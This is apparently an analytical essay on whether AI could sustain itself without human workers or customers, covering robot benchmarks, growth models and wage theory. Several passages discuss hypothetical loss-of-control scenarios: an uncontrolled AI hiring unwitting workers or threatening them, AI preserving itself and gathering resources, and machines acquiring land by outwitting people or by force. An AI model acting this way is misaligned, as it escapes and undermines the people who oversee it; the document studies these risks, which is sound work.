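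The test depends on what people have handed over to machines as well as on what machines can do. Suppose AI systems could run power stations but people still ran all of them. If those people died, the machines might not get enough robots there before the grid failed. Cotra considers this an advantage of her definition, because it exposes a real disagreement. She expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, so they could agree with her about what AI will be able to do and still expect it to pass the test much later.

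### From quartz to power lines

The first work robots would have to take over from people is repairing power lines, cooling systems and the buildings that house the chips. Installed chips would run for years without replacements, but backup power at a data centre lasts only hours or days, so the AI systems would need working robots at the power stations almost immediately.

Making more copies is harder. At first the AI systems could make their software more efficient and so fit more copies on the same chips. When those gains ran out, they would need new hardware, according to Planned Obsolescence. Robots would dig high-purity quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which use light to print extremely fine patterns. They would also have to build data centres, power stations to run them, and eventually more lithography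 machines. In the longer term, the AI systems would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare disasters, such as solar storms that damage power grids.

### Two forecasts

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might manage all this. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI models, and Lee is a journalist who has often written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is about fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

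Cotra's forecast relies on AI research speeding up first. She expects that within a couple of years AI systems will be able to do this research without people, though badly, and that about three years later they will do it better without people. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

Lee reasons from what has happened to robots so far. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots bring lunch to people at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but he suspects that repairs and reliability took more work than he expected and that the business wasn't very profitable.

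### Hands or brains?

Lee's first doubt is whether robots can match human hands, which have many touch sensors and move very precisely. He says picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies.

Binder has good evidence for her side. Crude hands can do skilled work if a person controls them. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. The company Physical Intelligence taught its robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras and demonstrations. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had expected robots to need force sensors for both tasks.

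The robotics company XDOF tests AI models by having them control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 41.2 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The tests use a standard robot, so the improvement presumably came from the model.

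Household chores are still difficult for AI. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes tests in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new settings. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine. These failures could be due to the robot's hands or to the models controlling it. One way to find out would be to have a person operate the same simulated robot.

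Factories are more predictable than homes. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a trial of humanoid robots on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the required order, succeeding 96 percent of the time. One Google DeepMind model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. This division of labour fits Anthropic's finding that language models mostly fail when they move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the robot.

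Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robots made or how fast they worked, and it isn't clear what counted as a success. If the 96 percent refers to single brackets, only about two-thirds of ten-bracket containers would be right, and somebody would have to check every one. The new model also improved on less predictable work in the laboratory. Its success rate at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to 52 percent, which is still poor by a human cleaner's standards, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

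General-purpose models are also slow and expensive at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each finished task takes about half an hour and $115 of computing. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for that half-hour and would probably finish sooner. Playground calculates that if progress continues for a year at its pace since September, the best model will finish nine in ten, at about $12 each, but this projection relies on less than three months of data. At the average pace of the past two years, the best model would finish only about a quarter.

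Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the first GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements. The model is also too large to run inside a robot, so a robot using it would need a smaller onboard model in case the robot lost its internet connection. The roboticists Williams interviewed disagreed about whether general models would eventually replace specialised ones.

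### Building enough robots and keeping them running

Lee thinks durability is at least as big a problem as skill. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot would do about $5,000 of work in its first week. If it then wore out beyond repair, its owner would lose $25,000, but if a $500 motor fixed it, the robot would still be a bargain. The published results from the Mercedes-Benz trial don't include how long the robots ran, so they can't be used to judge durability.

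Cotra asks whether people could reasonably extrapolate from growing robot production, as they do with solar panels, once robot bodies are good enough. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably once production takes off, but he doesn't think a useful humanoid robot exists yet. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

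Cotra says manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, assuming none wore out. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when to start counting and how many robots would be enough.

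Factories already use far more robots of other kinds than humanoids. China installed nearly 300,000 factory robots in one year and had more than two million in use, according to a 2025 issue of the newsletter Superhuman AI. Lee expects simple, specialised machines like these to stay cheaper than humanoids for most work. Politics could also slow production outside China. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, although Chinese factories build many of the robots that might run Western software.

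### Odd jobs

Specialised machines usually leave something for a person to do. A robot arm bolted to the floor may need someone to bring it a box of parts, and a self-driving lorry may need someone to unload it. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people to keep the rest, such as replacing cables on telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect them. These tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one task, that person has to be in Chile.

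Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain the present AI population. She thinks that number could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing everything else. Lee thinks even a much more automated system would need tens of millions of people, though he isn't sure of the figure. Suppose 50 million people are needed now. If machines did 99 percent of the work, the remaining work would fill 500,000 full-time jobs. Getting down to 5,000 would require machines to do 99.99 percent. The real numbers would be higher, because one person can't split a job between a mine in Chile and a power station in Texas.

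Better product design could remove some manual jobs without better robots. Floppy materials are hard for robots to handle, so people still install the bundles of wires in cars. The manufacturing engineer who wrote *the economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a January 2026 LessWrong post, points out in a discussion of it that car makers can replace many of the wires with rigid metal parts. Similarly, refrigerator makers produce insulating foam inside the cavity it will fill, so nobody has to handle foam sheets.

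### What chip workers know

Lee's last argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how people use at work but haven't written down. Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks. Lee thinks the remaining people might take decades to restart the factories, because they would lack what thousands of people in Taiwan know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

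Cotra has two replies. Companies could train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers were still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Or AI systems could become such good learners that they could start from the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second reply assumes a large improvement over current models, which still struggle to learn on the job.

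Lee questions how profitable the first approach would be. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly to deal with faults, so replacing those workers would save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra expects a bigger gain from building more factories, since TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand. The interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that the United States lacks trained workers for the new factories it wants.

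Lee admits he doesn't know the chip industry well, and neither he nor Cotra gives figures for how automated it is. In large modern chip factories, overhead carriers move wafers between machines, but TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people. Some iron-ore mines in Western Australia use driverless trucks, supervised by staff in Perth more than a thousand kilometres away, but people still maintain the trucks. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and record what people and machines do at each step. Until that is done, any estimate of how many people AI depends on is mostly a guess.

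### One task in twenty

Even if machines learn to do nearly every task, the few left to people could limit what the economy can produce. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks weak links. In their model, extra output from one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well tasks can stand in for each other, at 0.5. Any value below 1 makes every task essential.

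Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks. A twentieth of the workers do each task, and each has an output of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

*Y* = 20 / (1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂ + … + 1/*y*₂₀),

where *y*₁ is the output of the first task, and so on. Total output also starts at 1. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks completely. The table gives total output in two cases: the displaced workers stay idle, or they all move to the last task and raise its output to 20.

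| Output of each automated task | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 83 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 400 |

Binder's answer to the weak-links argument corresponds to the 20 in the last column. He argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other tasks can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before there are too few people. He expects that we will probably have automated the last task by then.

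This works only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task and live where it needs to be done. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that a steelworker can't instantly become a translator. But Jones and Tonetti also assume that workers can move between tasks, so they don't differ from Binder on this point.

Jones and Tonetti still predict very little extra growth. In their main simulation, output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be if growth didn't speed up, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Output follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep a few forever, so the low figures seem to come mainly from the many tasks people would still be doing in the meantime. They base the pace of automation on history, partly by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over at various dates, and they warn that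 the numbers will change. Binder, by contrast, starts by assuming AI that can already do nearly all human work.

Computers are good evidence that weak links matter. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50 million-fold since the 1970s, but the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. As computing became abundant, it became cheap, and scarcer inputs took a larger share of that income.

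The LessWrong post objects to treating the whole economy as one production line, where automating a share *X* of the economy can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *X*). That limit is 20 when *X* is 0.95, as in the middle column. It argues that industry can grow tenfold without ten times as many lawsuits or doctor's appointments. Automated mines and factories could make most of their own equipment and trade for the rest, such as chips, and their robots wouldn't need schools or hospitals.

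Another commenter replies that almost everything depends on steel, concrete and copper wire, directly or through a few suppliers, so a self-contained core would have to be as large as the economy of a big country. The author agrees that it would be very large, but thinks it could be much smaller than today's manufacturing industry, most of which serves consumers. The argument also requires AI that can design and adjust industrial machinery. The author wrote that language models in early 2026 couldn't design anything mechanical. By September, as Williams reports, GPT-6 Astra could make a 3D model of a car's transmission, though that is still some way from a working transmission.

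The two sides disagree mainly about whether making more machines always requires more work that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti assume it does, because every task in their model is essential to all output. The post assumes that most of the tasks machines can't do are outside the industrial core, and Binder similarly says industrial growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. This is plausible for babysitters but less so for technicians in chip factories. A core that bought its chips from factories run by people could grow quickly for a while, but it would fail Cotra's test.

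### When AI gives the orders

AI may be able to direct people before it can do without them, as in the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion. Cotra imagines unskilled workers taking an AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't tolerate an AI system running a whole society this way. But Luna, the AI shop manager, already gives human employees their daily instructions, and workers may not much mind taking instructions from an AI if the job is otherwise ordinary.

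Workers might not know what they were helping with. Someone who replaces a fan in a data centre usually doesn't know what the computers there are doing. An AI system that was no longer under its owners' control could hire such a person through an ordinary maintenance company.

The earpiece would also make workers easier to replace. A chip technician who knows how to keep an unreliable machine running has a strong bargaining position. If the AI system has that knowledge and can explain each step, almost anyone nearby with steady hands could do the job. AI could still depend completely on human labour without depending on any particular worker.

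The number of workers matters too. If AI needed tens of millions of people, a large strike could stop it, though organising one across so many countries would be hard. If it needed only a few thousand, it could more easily find enough people who were willing to help or whom it could threaten, which is why Cotra thinks it really matters whether AI needs a million people or a thousand. Those few thousand workers could still have considerable power if they had rare skills or worked in hard-to-reach places, but everyone else could no longer stop the machines by refusing to work.

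## Could an economy keep going without human customers?

Martin Ford, who has written books on automation, argues in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013) that if machines did all the work, production would stop for lack of buyers because people would have no wages to spend. He argues that every chain of purchases has to end with a person or a government that wants something for its own sake. A robot in a car factory uses electricity and spare parts, but its owner will switch it off if nobody buys cars.

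Ford's definition of final demand is narrower than the usual one, which includes investment. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divides American spending in 2018 into $13.9 trillion of consumption by people, $3.5 trillion of government spending and $3.6 trillion of investment, which he counts as absorbed by machines. Ford could reply that firms invested only because they expected to sell to people later. One of his readers made a better argument, commenting that robots that mined, manufactured and built more robots could keep going even though they might not be an economy by Ford's definition.

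### When the owners have had enough

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, works out when Ford would be right. Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Machines take over both jobs, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 items, but the owners want only 200 in total, so most of the machines sit idle.

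His numerical example starts with an output of 100, and workers receive 60 percent of it. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so together they spend an average of 62 cents. They also spend 38 units regardless of income. Output settles where it equals spending, at 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. If automation cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, average spending falls to 23.5 cents per extra dollar. Lower prices raise the fixed part to about 40, but output still falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

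This happens only if the owners neither spend the rest of their income nor invest it. In a version with investment, Imas finds that investment would have to exceed half of output to keep output at 100. He thinks this is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments to make. But Binder's robot economy, which could double in about a year, would offer many such investments. Imas thinks the economy probably won't shrink, and in a June 2026 interview with Patel he called the conditions for it to shrink "very implausible". Ford's objection therefore depends on whether owners would keep paying for machines whose main use is to make more machines.

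### A mine and a robot factory

The writer Scott Alexander imagined an economy without human customers in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its batteries end up in a car that takes a child to soccer practice. The company replaces its workers and then its chief executive with machines to increase profits. An automated fund buys the company, and its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could keep growing, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless".

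Alexander's simplest version has only two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will sell for money, or for the other's product if the price is low enough. He gives no figures, but suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes in a year before it wears out. Suppose also that steel costs $1,000 a tonne and a robot costs $11,000. The robot maker spends $10,000 on steel for each robot, so it makes a profit of $1,000. The steel company pays $11,000 for a robot that produces $12,000 worth of steel, so it also makes $1,000.

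The first money has to come from outside. Suppose human investors give the robot maker $1 million, and give the steel company $100,000 and 1,000 tonnes of steel. The robot maker buys the steel for $1 million and builds 100 robots. The steel company now has $1.1 million and spends it all on the robots, which produce 1,200 tonnes of steel. The robot maker then spends its $1.1 million on 1,100 tonnes, and the same money can go back and forth every year without a person buying anything.

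But the fixed amount of money limits growth. The robot maker can build 110 robots, but the steel company can afford only 100 of them and has 100 tonnes of steel left over. The companies could swap the leftover robots and steel, borrow, or cut their prices. If all the steel went into robots, their number would grow by 20 percent a year and double in just under four years. If a robot produced less than 10 tonnes of steel, the loop would shrink, as von Neumann's model would predict.

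If the robot maker raises its price to $12,500, the steel company stops buying, because a robot produces only $12,000 worth of steel. The robot maker then loses its only customer. Both companies could profit from the trade again if the robot maker lowered its price or the steel company charged $1,100 a tonne. The loop can work at any level of prices as long as a robot's price stays between that of 10 and 12 tonnes of steel. Pricing software doesn't always keep to such limits. Alexander mentions two programs that accidentally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. If the two companies' software raised prices this way, the companies would run out of cash long before prices got that high.

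Real mining robots also need motors, chips and electricity. If the suppliers wanted to be paid in things people use, the loop would have to sell some of its steel to the human economy. A completely closed loop would need something like the self-contained industrial core discussed in the previous section, which might be as large as the economy of a big country. Alexander admits he doesn't know whether such a complicated loop could form.

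### Could the loop break away?

Alexander himself doubts that an economy would keep going without human customers. He argues that the first companies sold things to people and later companies sold things to those companies, so every layer of business ultimately serves people. No one would pay to create a loop of companies that served no people, because no one would have a use for it. He also thinks the money in every automated fund must originally have come from people, which would make them the "stockholders of last resort", though he adds, "is this right?"

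Accidents could weaken the chain. If 1 percent of each layer's work were useless to the layer before it, after 100 layers only 37 percent would still serve anyone at the start. Alexander's example is a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit tiny delays in market information. He isn't sure whose needs that would serve.

His argument is better at explaining how companies start than why they continue. A steel company founded to supply carmakers has no commercial reason to ask whether its steel eventually helps anybody. If people can no longer afford cars and the carmakers close, it can sell the same steel to a robot maker. A loop could therefore separate from human customers without anyone planning it, as orders from machine makers gradually replaced orders from companies that serve people.

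But a loop that had lost its human customers would still have human owners. The 100 robots in the example produce 200 tonnes more steel a year than it takes to replace them, and the owners could sell that steel and spend the money on themselves. As one of Alexander's readers pointed out, full automation would leave at least a few million very rich people who still wanted things. Alexander wonders whether their wants could keep up if the economy grew much faster than the population, and suggests that it might end up fetching them glacier water from Pluto.

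### Korinek's machine economy

Anton Korinek's model makes no basic distinction between customers and equipment. People and machines are both "entities" that absorb resources and supply services. The number of each changes according to

*N*′ = *G*(*x*) × *N*,

where *N* is the number this year, *N*′ is the number next year, and *G* depends on *x*, the resources each one absorbs. When each absorbs just enough to keep the number steady, *G* is 1. A machine doesn't have to be conscious or want anything for this to apply. Korinek compares people to farm horses, which lived alongside them for centuries until tractors made the horses useless in agriculture.

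Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple version in which people and machines can do the same work:

*Y* = *T*^*α* × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−*α*).

Here *Y* is output, *T* is land or another resource in fixed supply, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of people and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are how productive they are, and *α* is the share of output that goes to landowners. For illustration, let *T* be 100 and *α* be a half. A machine does as much work as a person but needs only a quarter of a unit of output a year, while a person needs one unit. The economy then settles at these numbers:

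| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| People own all the land | 133 | 267 | 200 |
| People and machines own half each | 93 | 872 | 311 |
| Machines own all the land | 0 | 1,600 | 400 |

If people own all the land, machines make them better off. Competition from machines cuts wages to a quarter of what a person needs, but rent supplies the other three quarters. If machines own the land, people have only their wages, which cover an eighth of what they need, so none survive.

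The last row is what Korinek calls an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines". Machines produce everything, and all of their output goes to maintaining machines. He says it is a fallacy that such an economy would need people as a source of demand. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he repeats that the economy doesn't need people to function, but adds that he doesn't think we want such an economy.

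The model also assumes that the human population grows until everyone has just enough to live on, which hasn't been true of rich countries for a long time. The first column is more useful as a rough guide to how much people could consume in total.

Korinek shows that if machines keep getting more productive, the number of people and the value of their work both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

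- People keep all the property rights.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources needed to make people's goods.
- Machines need something that only human work can provide.

Machines currently still need human work, and people still hold the property rights because no AI system can legally own anything. The remaining condition, that machines don't compete with people for resources, offers little protection because machines already use land and energy that people need.

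Better machines aren't a threat in themselves. If a machine in the example needed only a tenth of a unit and people kept half the land, the economy could support 203 people instead of 93. People lose if machines keep acquiring more of the land. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests that machines might do this by being more productive and saving more patiently than people, or outside the market by outwitting people or using force. But the model shows only that a machine economy could sustain itself, not why people would let machines own land.

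### Who does the buying today

"Machine absorption" can mean investment by companies that people own, purchases by AI systems for goals that people gave them, or purchases by AI systems for their own goals. How much people control the spending differs greatly among the three.

Nearly all of the machine economy today is investment by human-owned companies. According to the Darden School of Business, Korinek estimated that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy barely grew. But people and their companies ordered the machines, presumably to make money, and could have stopped ordering them.

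AI systems also buy things to meet goals that people have set, as when Luna, the AI shop manager, orders candles. The amounts are tiny so far. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that do scientific research to pay other agents for the materials and energy their organisations need. Agents would then be buying on a larger scale, but still for human purposes.

There is no good evidence that any AI system yet spends money for its own purposes. *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents should own assets, but says they have "no autonomous drive for survival or prosperity". The agents in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds did act to keep themselves running, but only under rules the researchers had written.

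Spending for an assigned goal could still look like spending for its own sake. Korinek cites the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself and gather resources whatever its final goal is, because both help it achieve that goal. An agent told to maximise profit might therefore keep buying spare servers. The two kinds of spending differ in practice if someone can still change the goal. Alexander imagines a philanthropist setting up an automated charity to support mathematical research. If the philanthropist died and left nobody in charge, the charity would go on spending for a human purpose that no living person could change.

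### Would companies that reinvest everything take over?

Alexander expects such a charity to have little influence, because it might hold only 0.1 percent of the economy's money. But if everyone earned 20 percent a year on their money, and the charity reinvested all its earnings while everyone else spent half of theirs, the charity would own half the economy after about 79 years. Patel argues more generally that the companies and AI systems that reinvest most grow fastest, so a few of them could eventually determine what the whole economy produces. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) predict that full automation would probably leave the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of "all the galaxies".

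In the charity example, people's spending would have grown more than 1,800-fold in those 79 years, so they would not be poor even as their share of the economy shrank. But the charity's wealth would have grown about 1.8 million-fold, and anyone earning 20 percent a year for that long would probably run short of land or energy. With returns of 4 percent, the charity would need about 356 years to reach half. Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can accumulate endlessly only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting, an assumption he considers extreme.

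Rich people have also tended to break up their own fortunes. In the interview, Imas says that industrialists usually want to be admired, and that many built libraries. Others left their money to heirs who squandered it or to foundations that spent it. Patel replies that these fortunes broke up because their owners died, whereas an automated company could last indefinitely. It could keep reinvesting after its owners died if they had given up the power to change its policy.

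Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, give the selection argument some support. They modelled companies whose earnings vary randomly and whose managers decide how much to pay out. A company that maximises profits, meaning the value of its payments to investors, pays out all reserves above a certain level. A run of losses is therefore almost certain to use up its reserves eventually, and the company fails. A company that pays out a steady amount below its average earnings can build up ever-larger reserves and has some chance of surviving forever. After a long time, nearly all surviving companies are ones that didn't maximise profits.

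The surviving companies in Dutta and Radner's model can still pay their investors every year. A company that earned an average of $10 million a year, for example, could pay out $8 million and keep the rest. The model favours companies that save over those that pay out as much as possible, but it doesn't show that companies have to stop paying people. It also assumes that returns fall as a company grows, and Dutta and Radner say that takeovers might change the result. Shareholders who wanted their money could sell a hoarding company to a buyer who would pay out its savings.

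Even a company that reinvests all its profits usually does so because its owners want it to. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but he prefers to have it build data centres. That is a human owner's choice, and he could change his mind. To create a company or an AI system that owed nothing to anybody, somebody would have to give up that choice and all the future profits.

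Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, says there is little direct commercial reason to build agents that act independently of their owners, since an agent is worth more to its owner if it follows the owner's wishes. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, from hostile people or from companies gradually giving their systems more freedom because it is profitable. Millidge is otherwise pessimistic about owners keeping control, but his point about incentives is persuasive. The lack of incentive makes independent agents less likely to appear, though it wouldn't stop an existing one from growing.

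Governments could stop it by taxing what it saves. If a government took half the charity's earnings, the charity would grow no faster than everyone else and its share would stay at 0.1 percent. In the two-company loop, a government could cut growth from 20 to 10 percent by taking one of the two spare tonnes of steel each robot produces, and could sell that steel to pay for things people want. Millidge thinks people's political power will probably last longer than their economic power and could bring them a considerable part of the surplus.

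A tax works only if the government can find the business and collect from it. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing app that runs itself, takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep working unless the police also arrested the drivers and passengers. Steelworks and robot factories are much easier to tax, because they can't be hidden or quickly moved abroad.

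## What would happen to people's power as workers and buyers?

People could lose much of their influence over wages and prices long before machines stopped needing human customers. A worker's market power depends on whether anyone needs the work, how many other people can do it, and whether the worker can afford to refuse. Hospitals need cleaners as much as surgeons, but far more people can clean, so cleaners earn less. Even a surgeon with large debts and only one hospital nearby may have to accept poor terms.

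Buyers' power comes from much the same sources. A supermarket can do without any one customer but not without all of them, and a customer with another shop nearby can refuse a high price. Machine workers would make people less necessary and less scarce. Shopping agents might make it easier for people to refuse, at least when they are buying.

### When machines can do the same work

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, work out what happens to wages when machines can do everything workers can. Output is

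*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*),

where *K* is capital such as buildings and ordinary machinery, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. The two kinds of labour simply add up, so an employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work.

Suppose output is the square root of *K* × (*H* + *M*), where *K* is capital, *H* is the number of human workers and *M* is the number of machine workers. With 100 units of capital, 100 human workers and no machines, output is 100, and the workers get half of it. Adding one machine worker raises output by about 0.5, which goes to the machine's owner. But labour is slightly less scarce, so the 100 people together lose about 0.25, and the owners of capital gain about the same amount.

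Larger changes work like this:

| | Output | Wage per person | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 300 machine workers, same capital | 200 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 300 machine workers, four times the capital | 400 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 2,400 machine workers, with fixed land instead of capital | 500 | 0.10 | 2% |

In the third row, investors have built enough offices and equipment for the machine workers to use, and wages are back where they started. Korinek and Stiglitz say this wouldn't be too bad for workers who cared only about their absolute income. But they cite research suggesting that the extra capital could take decades to build, and wages could be lower in the meantime.

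Nobody can build more land, however, and in the last row wages fall by four-fifths while landowners' income rises from 50 to 250. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the owners of land and other scarce natural resources would eventually collect all the gains. Energy would also be scarce if demand from machines grew faster than people or robots could build power stations. Even if wages held steady, workers might have to compete for housing with people who had grown rich from rents, and move further from the city centre.

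If wages fell below the cost of living, mass unemployment could follow, because people who can't afford enough food can't do useful work for long. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that governments could tax land to compensate workers without reducing the amount of land. But workers would have to win that tax through politics, since a strike would do little harm to an economy with plenty of machine workers.

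### The price of a replacement

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages, though not about workers' share of income. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He calls the tasks that growth depends on bottlenecks and the rest supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck tasks but may leave some supplementary ones entirely to people.

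In Restrepo's model, *α* is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of a given kind of human work. Wages end up close to *α* times what a unit of computing could earn elsewhere. Output becomes proportional to the economy's total computing plus the computing needed to replace all its workers. If the economy had 99 times as much computing as it would take to replace its workers, the workers would receive 1 percent of output.

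Workers' wages wouldn't have to fall for this to happen, because total output would have grown so much. In Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, wages fall mainly because land runs short. Restrepo's model leaves out land and includes only work and computing, so wages can't fall for that reason. They could still fall in his model if AI needed less and less computing to do the same job.

Even a well-paid worker in this economy would have little bargaining power. If she asked for more than the going rate, her employer could rent computing power to do her job instead. A strike could still work until the employer arranged a replacement, which might take months in a chip factory but only minutes in an office that already used AI agents.

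### What comparative advantage guarantees

Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people in work, because AI systems' time could be too valuable to spend on everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of this argument. The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out tiny wages.

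Suppose a person makes 5 units of something in an hour, and an AI system makes 100 using computing worth $2. A unit from the AI system costs 2 cents, so the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. If the same computing could earn $1,000 an hour elsewhere, using it for this job would cost $10 a unit, and the person could earn up to $50. In general, the highest possible wage is

*w* = (*h* ÷ *a*) × *c*,

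where *h* is what the person makes in an hour, *a* is what the AI system makes, and *c* is what an hour of the computing could earn in its best other use.

| Value of an hour of computing | Cost of a unit made by AI | Most the person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| $300 | $3 | $15 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $50 |

Trade produces gains in every row, but nobody in a rich country could live on 10 cents an hour. The person would earn $15 an hour only if an hour of computing were worth $300. The wage therefore depends heavily on how scarce computing remains, and an economy of robot factories that doubled every year could produce a great deal of computing.

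The $50 wage could also fall. If better software let the AI system make 1,000 units with the same computing, the limit would drop to $5. The wage also depends on what customers will pay. If they would pay only $1 a unit, the person would earn no more than $5, even though nobody would use $1,000 of computing to make the product. And if computing were that valuable, its owners would presumably pay a lot for electricity and land for data centres, so $50 might not buy much.

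### Reasons human work might keep its value

These models mostly describe a world in which AI can do everything. Until then, the effect on wages depends partly on which tasks machines take over. *Expertise* (2025), by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, shows that when automation removes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. When automation removes the hard parts, more people can do the job and wages fall.

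Autor and Thompson found both effects in American occupations over about four decades. Computers took over routine calculations from accounting clerks, whose numbers fell but whose pay rose. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, and their numbers grew while their pay fell. A worker who gets step-by-step instructions from an AI system through an earpiece would be in the same position as the inventory clerks. The framework is a useful guide to the next few years, but it is less useful for a job in which machines can do all the tasks, because none of the workers' expertise would still be scarce.

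Customers may also want some things specifically because a person does them, in which case a machine can't replace the worker. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but people still pay to watch humans play. Live music, childcare and religious services may be similar.

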